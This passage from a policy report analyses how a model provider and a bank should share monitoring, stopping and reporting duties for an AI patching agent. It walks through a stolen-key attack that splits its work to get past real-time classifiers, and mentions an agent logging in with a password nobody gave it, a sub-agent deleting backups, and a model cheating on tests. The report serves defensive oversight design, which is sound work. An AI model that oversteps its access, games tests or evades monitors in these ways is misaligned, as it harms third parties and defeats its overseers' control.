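The paper favours systems like Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, a design from Wang's earlier work that attaches a certificate to each action and records its approval and outcome. Wang acknowledges that this connection could bias the analysis. The design would help the bank show who had approved a change, but it wouldn't help against a thief, who has no reason to ask for a certificate.

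### Dividing the work by layers

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), approved in May, comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project hosted by the standards body OASIS. It divides an AI system into five layers and assigns the work in each, rather than making one party responsible overall. The layers apply to the patching agent as follows.

| Layer | What it covers | Who answers for it |
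|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Policies, acceptable risk, legal compliance | Bank |
| Information | Which data the agent may use | Mostly the bank |
| Application | The agent, its tools and its guardrails | Application vendor, or the bank's engineers |
| Platform | The machines and services that run the model | Cloud host, or the provider if the bank buys directly |
| Model | Training, testing and documentation of weaknesses | Provider |

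CoSAI's central rule is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party, although others may help. The rule is a response to a familiar pattern in which, after an incident, the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud company blames the customer, and the application's developers blame the model.

CoSAI illustrates the rule with a customer-service chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection. The model provider is responsible for the model's vulnerability to such attacks and for documenting it. The platform company is responsible for keeping customers isolated from each other. The application developer should have built controls that kept the chatbot away from the data. The company using the chatbot should have classified the data and prepared an incident plan. Dividing responsibility this way is more useful than looking for a single culprit because each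 company learns what it has to fix.

For agents, CoSAI adds six levels of autonomy, from a search tool to an agent that makes decisions across several domains and is reviewed only afterward. The patching agent would be at level 3 if engineers watched it work and at level 4 if they dealt only with exceptions. At levels 2 and 3, the company should test every quarter whether it can override the agent. At level 4 and above, it should test the off switch monthly or after each deployment.

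CoSAI also gives example response times: five minutes to redirect an agent that is approaching a boundary, one minute to pause one that breaches a policy, and ten seconds to halt one that violates a safety rule. It assigns the ten-second decision to an "incident commander". Ten seconds is too short for a person to read an alert, understand it and act, so in practice the commander would have to authorise an automatic halt in advance.

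The framework is weakest on the most autonomous agents. At levels 4 and 5, CoSAI makes the agent platform provider and the application developer share accountability, which breaks its own rule of one accountable party. None of its responsibility tables covers detecting one attacker across several customers. CoSAI also leaves penalties and compensation to law and contracts, so the framework itself imposes no consequence on a company that neglects its layer.

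### Where the cloud analogy fails

CoSAI built its layers on the cloud industry's shared responsibility model, and much of the bank's arrangement does fit that model. Passwords, network rules, access rights and the separation of one customer from another already have owners. If an engineer leaves the agent's API key in a public code repository, the cloud rule that customers look after their own credentials gives the right answer. (CoSAI notes that Amazon, whose scheme is the best-known precedent, had not published a version for AI by May.)

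An agent, though, chooses its own next step, while a rented virtual machine runs the program its customer installs. Suppose the patching agent finds a password in a file and uses it to log in to a payments server. The bank left the password there and gave the agent broad network access. The provider trained a model that used a password nobody had given it. Either company could have prevented the login, but fixing one company's mistake wouldn't fix the other's.

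Norhashim's roundtable discussed whether a model is more like a raw material or a manufactured component. A developer looks more like a component maker, and should carry more liability, if its design choices strongly affect the finished product and only it knows the flaws in detail. A hosted frontier model is clearly a component by that test, because banks can't inspect its workings and two models given the same instructions may behave very differently.

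In a chain of agents, harm may occur without any identifiable fault. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes how each agent may carry out whatever its rules allow without questioning it, so a small misunderstanding grows as one agent passes work to the next. The bank's agent might tell a sub-agent to "clean up" after patching, and the sub-agent might delete the backups even though every permission check worked as designed. CoSAI suggests asking which layer's controls failed, but in this case that question would have no answer.

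The analogy also fails on privacy. Amazon can guard a building and isolate virtual machines without reading its customers' files. A model provider looking for misuse usually has to run software over the customer's content, so more safety work by the provider means less privacy for the bank.

The most serious failure is that a shared responsibility model can leave outsiders unprotected. The supplier and its customer divide the work, and each has some reason to insist that the other does its share, but a payroll company that the agent attacks has no contract with either. The bank and the provider could agree that the provider will store nothing and that the bank will review alerts on weekdays between nine and five. That might suit them both, but it would leave the payroll company exposed every night and weekend.

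### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that responsibility in such cases should fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, whom lawyers call the "cheapest cost avoider". The cost includes a company's loss of privacy and interruptions to legitimate work, as well as money. The principle gives no clear answer for monitoring as a whole, but it works fairly well for each of the five steps.

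| Step | Cheapest party | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Whichever company's machines handle the event | Copying the data elsewhere adds cost and risk |
| Detect | Provider for stolen keys and patterns across customers; bank for an agent that exceeds its permissions | The provider can compare accounts; the bank has the ticket and system logs |
| Investigate | Bank, unless the bank is the suspect or many customers are involved | It can check approvals in minutes, and its staff may read its data |
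| Stop | Provider for the model; bank for passwords and running commands | Each can act on its own systems at once |
| Report | Whoever first knows the victim's name | Passing the name on wastes time |

The only real choice about recording is who records the conversation, since both companies have it when the bank runs its own agent. The bank can store it at little extra cost. But the bank has no copy of the requests a thief sends with a stolen key, so the provider, or a system that receives data from the provider, has to record those.

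Who should investigate depends on who is allowed to read the text as well as who can understand it. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic's customers had objected to who did the review, not to review itself. The customers' own staff already had the training and clearance to read privileged or confidential material. That is a good reason to have the bank investigate, provided the provider has a way to proceed when the bank doesn't.

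Stopping an agent is harder, because a mistaken stop has a cost. In the earlier example, 9 of about 1,009 alerts were real, or odds of roughly 1 to 111. Blocking access on every alert would therefore be justified on average only if the harm prevented in a real case is more than 111 times the cost of a mistaken block. If the provider suspends the bank's whole account and a mistake costs $50,000 in interrupted work, the block would have to prevent more than $5.5 million of harm in each real case. If it freezes one API key and a mistake costs $2,000, the threshold drops to about $222,000. A provider that can make small, precise stops is therefore justified in acting much earlier.

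Some commands should require a person's approval before they run, even when nothing has gone wrong. Tomašev and colleagues argue that irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database, need stricter limits than reversible ones. The bank can set those limits most easily because it knows whether a backup exists.

Calabresi's principle identifies who should act, but that party may have little reason to. The provider is best placed to notice a stolen key, yet its standard contract requires the bank to indemnify the provider for misuse. The bank can often stop the agent most easily, but it will weigh the cost of an interruption against its own losses, not the payroll company's. Liability to the victim would partly correct this. Norhashim's roundtable also considered insurance, but insurers need good information about the risks, and an insured company may take less care.

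### A stolen key on a Friday night

One incident shows how these duties fit together. A thief copies the patching agent's API key and standing instructions from a badly protected code repository. On Friday at 10 p.m., the thief starts a copy of the agent on a rented server and points it at a payroll company. To the provider, the requests look like the bank's normal patching work because they use the same key, instructions and tools. The bank's own servers aren't involved, so its process and network logs don't record the attack.

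The timings below are invented for illustration. In this example, the thief divides the work well enough to get past the real-time classifiers and reaches the payroll company's database after 15 hours, close to the median time in AISI's test. The bank buys directly from the provider and has made no special arrangements for alerts. The attack starts at hour 0.

| Step | Default retention | Plain ZDR | Customer-held records |
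|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Provider stores the thief's requests | Provider keeps scores and counts | Bank's storage holds the thief's requests |
| Detect | Hour 6 | Hour 12 | Hour 6 |
| Investigate | Hour 8, by the provider | Hour 59, by the bank | Hour 18, by the bank |
| Stop | Hour 9 | Hour 60 | Hour 19 |
| Report to the payroll company | Hour 33 | Nobody knows whom to tell | Hour 24 |
| Longest delay | 24 hours of legal review | 47 hours with an unread email | 12 hours in the alert queue |

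#### Default retention

The provider's software compares the night's requests with the account's history and raises an alert at hour 6. A reviewer opens it two hours later and finds commands aimed at machines with another company's name. The reviewer freezes the key at hour 9, six hours before the thief would have reached the database, because the bank is unlikely to have been hired to test that company's defences.

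The provider then delays its warning by a day while its lawyers decide whether the confidentiality clause allows it to tell the payroll company anything. By then, the thief may have installed a back door in the company's systems that would still work after the key is frozen. Freezing the key quickly limits the damage, but only the payroll company can remove the intruder.

#### Plain ZDR

Without stored text, the provider has only the account's scores, request counts and hours of use. Suppose these don't look unusual until hour 12. The provider isn't confident enough to cut off a bank, so it emails the registered contact, who reads the message on Monday at 9 a.m. The bank quickly sees that its own software didn't send the requests, and it revokes the key at hour 60. By then the thief has had access to the database for 45 hours.

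Nobody can identify the victim from the provider's or the bank's records, so the payroll company will have to discover the break-in itself, perhaps weeks later.

#### Customer-held records

Under EFS, for example, the monitoring software could raise the same alert at hour 6, but it would go to the bank, where it would wait behind a dozen others until Saturday afternoon because most alerts of this sort have been false. An analyst would open it at hour 18, see within a few minutes that the bank never sent the requests, and revoke the key at hour 19. That would be four hours too late to protect the database, but the analyst could read the payroll company's name in the records and get permission to warn it that evening.

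The bank can tell almost at once that the requests aren't its own, which the provider's reviewer has to infer. If the bank had opened the alert when it arrived, it could have stopped the thief sooner than the provider did under default retention.

Different assumptions would change the order of the results. A provider with a slow review team could do worse than an attentive bank, and a thief who took only five hours, as AISI's fastest run did, would beat all three arrangements. The delays are more instructive than the totals, because detection takes at most 12 hours in this example and the longest delay in each case comes after a computer has detected something.

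Involving more companies would cause further delays. If the stolen key belonged to an application vendor, the provider would have to ask the vendor, which would then have to work out whose traffic it was. On Bedrock, Amazon would do the monitoring instead of the provider, and the provider might hear nothing about the incident.

A cheaper defence comes before all five steps. If the provider lets the bank restrict a key to the bank's own network addresses, a copied key won't work on a rented server. The thief would have to operate from inside the bank's network, where the bank's logs could record the activity.

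### What the contract would have to say

A contract could remove most of these delays without changing who stores the prompts. The figures below are suggestions, and a small company would need looser ones.

| Term | A workable version | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Named contacts | A staffed security desk on each side, with a phone number and a deputy | The unread email |
| Response times | Acknowledge a severe alert within 30 minutes and decide about the key within an hour | The alert queue |
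| Authority to suspend | The provider may freeze one key if the bank doesn't answer in time; the bank's duty analyst may do so without a manager | Waiting for permission |
| Evidence preservation | A severe alert starts the saving of that key's traffic and blocks deletion of existing records | Missing text under ZDR |
| Joint drills | Four a year, unannounced, at least one at night or on a weekend | Procedures that nobody has tried |
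| Notice to outsiders | Either company may warn a likely victim within four hours of the stop, without sending prompts | Legal review during the attack |

With these terms, the bank under ZDR would answer the provider's call by 12.5 hours into the attack and could revoke the key by hour 13, two hours before the thief reached the database. If the bank kept its own records, it would revoke the key by hour 7. Under default retention, the provider would still freeze the key at hour 9, but the payroll company would hear about the attack by hour 13 instead of hour 33. In this example, having someone answer the phone on a Saturday saves more time than storing prompts for 30 days.

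If an alert might concern the agent's administrator, the provider shouldn't send it only to that administrator. A second contact in the bank's compliance department would make it harder for one person to conceal a case.

Authority to suspend is the term most likely to cause a dispute. The provider already has broad rights to suspend, so the bank would mainly be asking it to use the narrowest measure available. If each job had its own key, the provider could freeze the suspicious job while the others continued. The contract should also say who pays for a mistaken freeze. If the provider always paid, it would hesitate too long, and if it never paid, it would have less reason to check first. One compromise is to excuse the provider from paying if it called the named contact and nobody answered.

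Under EFS, the bank also has to tell Anthropic what it found. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) says that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and then reports back. A deadline for that report would be useful, as would a rule for what Anthropic does if the report doesn't arrive. Otherwise a customer could delay the response by not reporting.

The clause could preserve evidence and keep most of ZDR's protection by applying only to requests from outside the bank's registered network addresses. Those requests are probably the thief's, so saving them would expose little of the bank's confidential work. A few could be enough to identify the victim, since each one normally repeats the conversation so far. A law firm might still refuse the clause, because its own lawyers sometimes work from hotels and their requests would be saved too.

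Because real alerts are rare, drills would help staff practice responding to them. In the earlier calculation, the average customer received a real alert every four and a half years, so four drills a year would give its staff 18 practice cases for each real one. The provider could run a harmless imitation of an attack with a marked key, and both companies could measure how long each step took. CoSAI recommends tabletop exercises and tests of coordination with vendors, but a tabletop exercise wouldn't show whether anyone answers the emergency number.

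The clause on warning outsiders mainly protects people who will never see the contract. A warning could give the time of the attack, the network addresses and the affected machines, and leave out the conversation. Whichever company can identify the victim should have to send the warning, and either should be allowed to send it if the other is slow. The contract could also let the payroll company sue if nobody warned it, though neither the provider nor the enterprise has much reason to offer that.

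Many deployers can't negotiate any of this. Norhashim's roundtable noted that contracts become "take it or leave it" when there are few developers to choose from. Banks have some bargaining power as a group. When Anthropic designed EFS, it consulted the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. The discussions with banks covered who holds the data and the keys, and when a person may look at the data. The same group could presumably ask for response times and weekend contacts. A software company with ten employees would depend on the provider to put such terms in its standard contract, or on the law to require them.

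### Sharing signals between providers

A contract between the bank and its provider doesn't help if the thief switches to another provider with another stolen key. To warn each other, the leading developers have a voluntary agreement, signed in March 2025 by members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about dangerous uses and weaknesses of their models. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participating members as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

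The agreement covers three categories of information.

- Vulnerabilities, such as a new jailbreak or another way round a model's safeguards.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members may share details of suspected attackers, their methods and technical indicators.
- Capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve monitoring, test a model or prepare for incidents. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law, since its members are rivals.

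The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported in February 2026 that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and had used them to improve their systems. But the Forum didn't say how many warnings members had exchanged, how quickly, or whether any had stopped an attack. Because the Forum represents these companies, its description of the results as "promising" is weak evidence.

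In the Friday-night incident, the provider could use the threats category to send the other members the address of the thief's server. It would know that address even under ZDR, because the requests came from there. The other members could then search for it, although a competent thief would have changed it. Linking four ordinary-looking accounts at four providers is much harder, and a collection of jailbreaks doesn't help. The members would have to exchange information about particular accounts before any account was clearly harmful, which raises the privacy problem again.

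The membership also has gaps. It includes neither xAI, whose Grok 4.7 cheated in half of Gray Swan's test runs, nor any Chinese developer. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier AI companies and is exploring arrangements with governments. Deployers such as the bank aren't part of the agreement either, although they have the logs of what an agent did.

The Forum keeps voluntary sharing separate from incident reports to regulators. It argues that companies would share less if a voluntary warning could trigger a legal duty to report. That is probably true, but the companies making this argument are also the ones that would have to report. A rule could bar the use of these warnings as evidence while still requiring a company to report once it confirms serious harm.

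Hersman wants to go further and create an AI threat fusion center, where the government and AI companies would pool information about dangerous misuse. Providers lack the government's classified intelligence about hostile groups, but they know how people try to misuse their models. Hersman sees the June takedown as an example of what happens without such a center, because both sides had to invent procedures during a crisis. The need may be greater for biological threats, where companies and government have fewer established channels than for cyberattacks. Other policy institutes have made related proposals, including one for a federal "fusion point" for information about AI risks.

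An outside body could also look for the same customer or attacker at several providers, which no single provider can do, if each provider sent it scrambled account identifiers and risk scores. It would have no sales to protect. However, it would hold highly sensitive data, and a company might be reluctant to contribute if the government had just forced it to withdraw its models. Hersman acknowledges that trust is low. The body would also know too little about the bank's operations to judge whether a particular scan had approval, so it could add to the bank's alerts but not clear them.

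The United States has made only partial progress. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, says that a White House task force on AI discussed on 12 November how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. The 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information was then close to expiring. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that the group didn't include CISA, the federal agency that normally works with operators of critical infrastructure on cybersecurity. Experts told Geller that this could hamper work with those operators. For a bank whose key is stolen on a Friday night, the most useful part of the existing system is therefore still a direct line to its provider, if it has arranged one.
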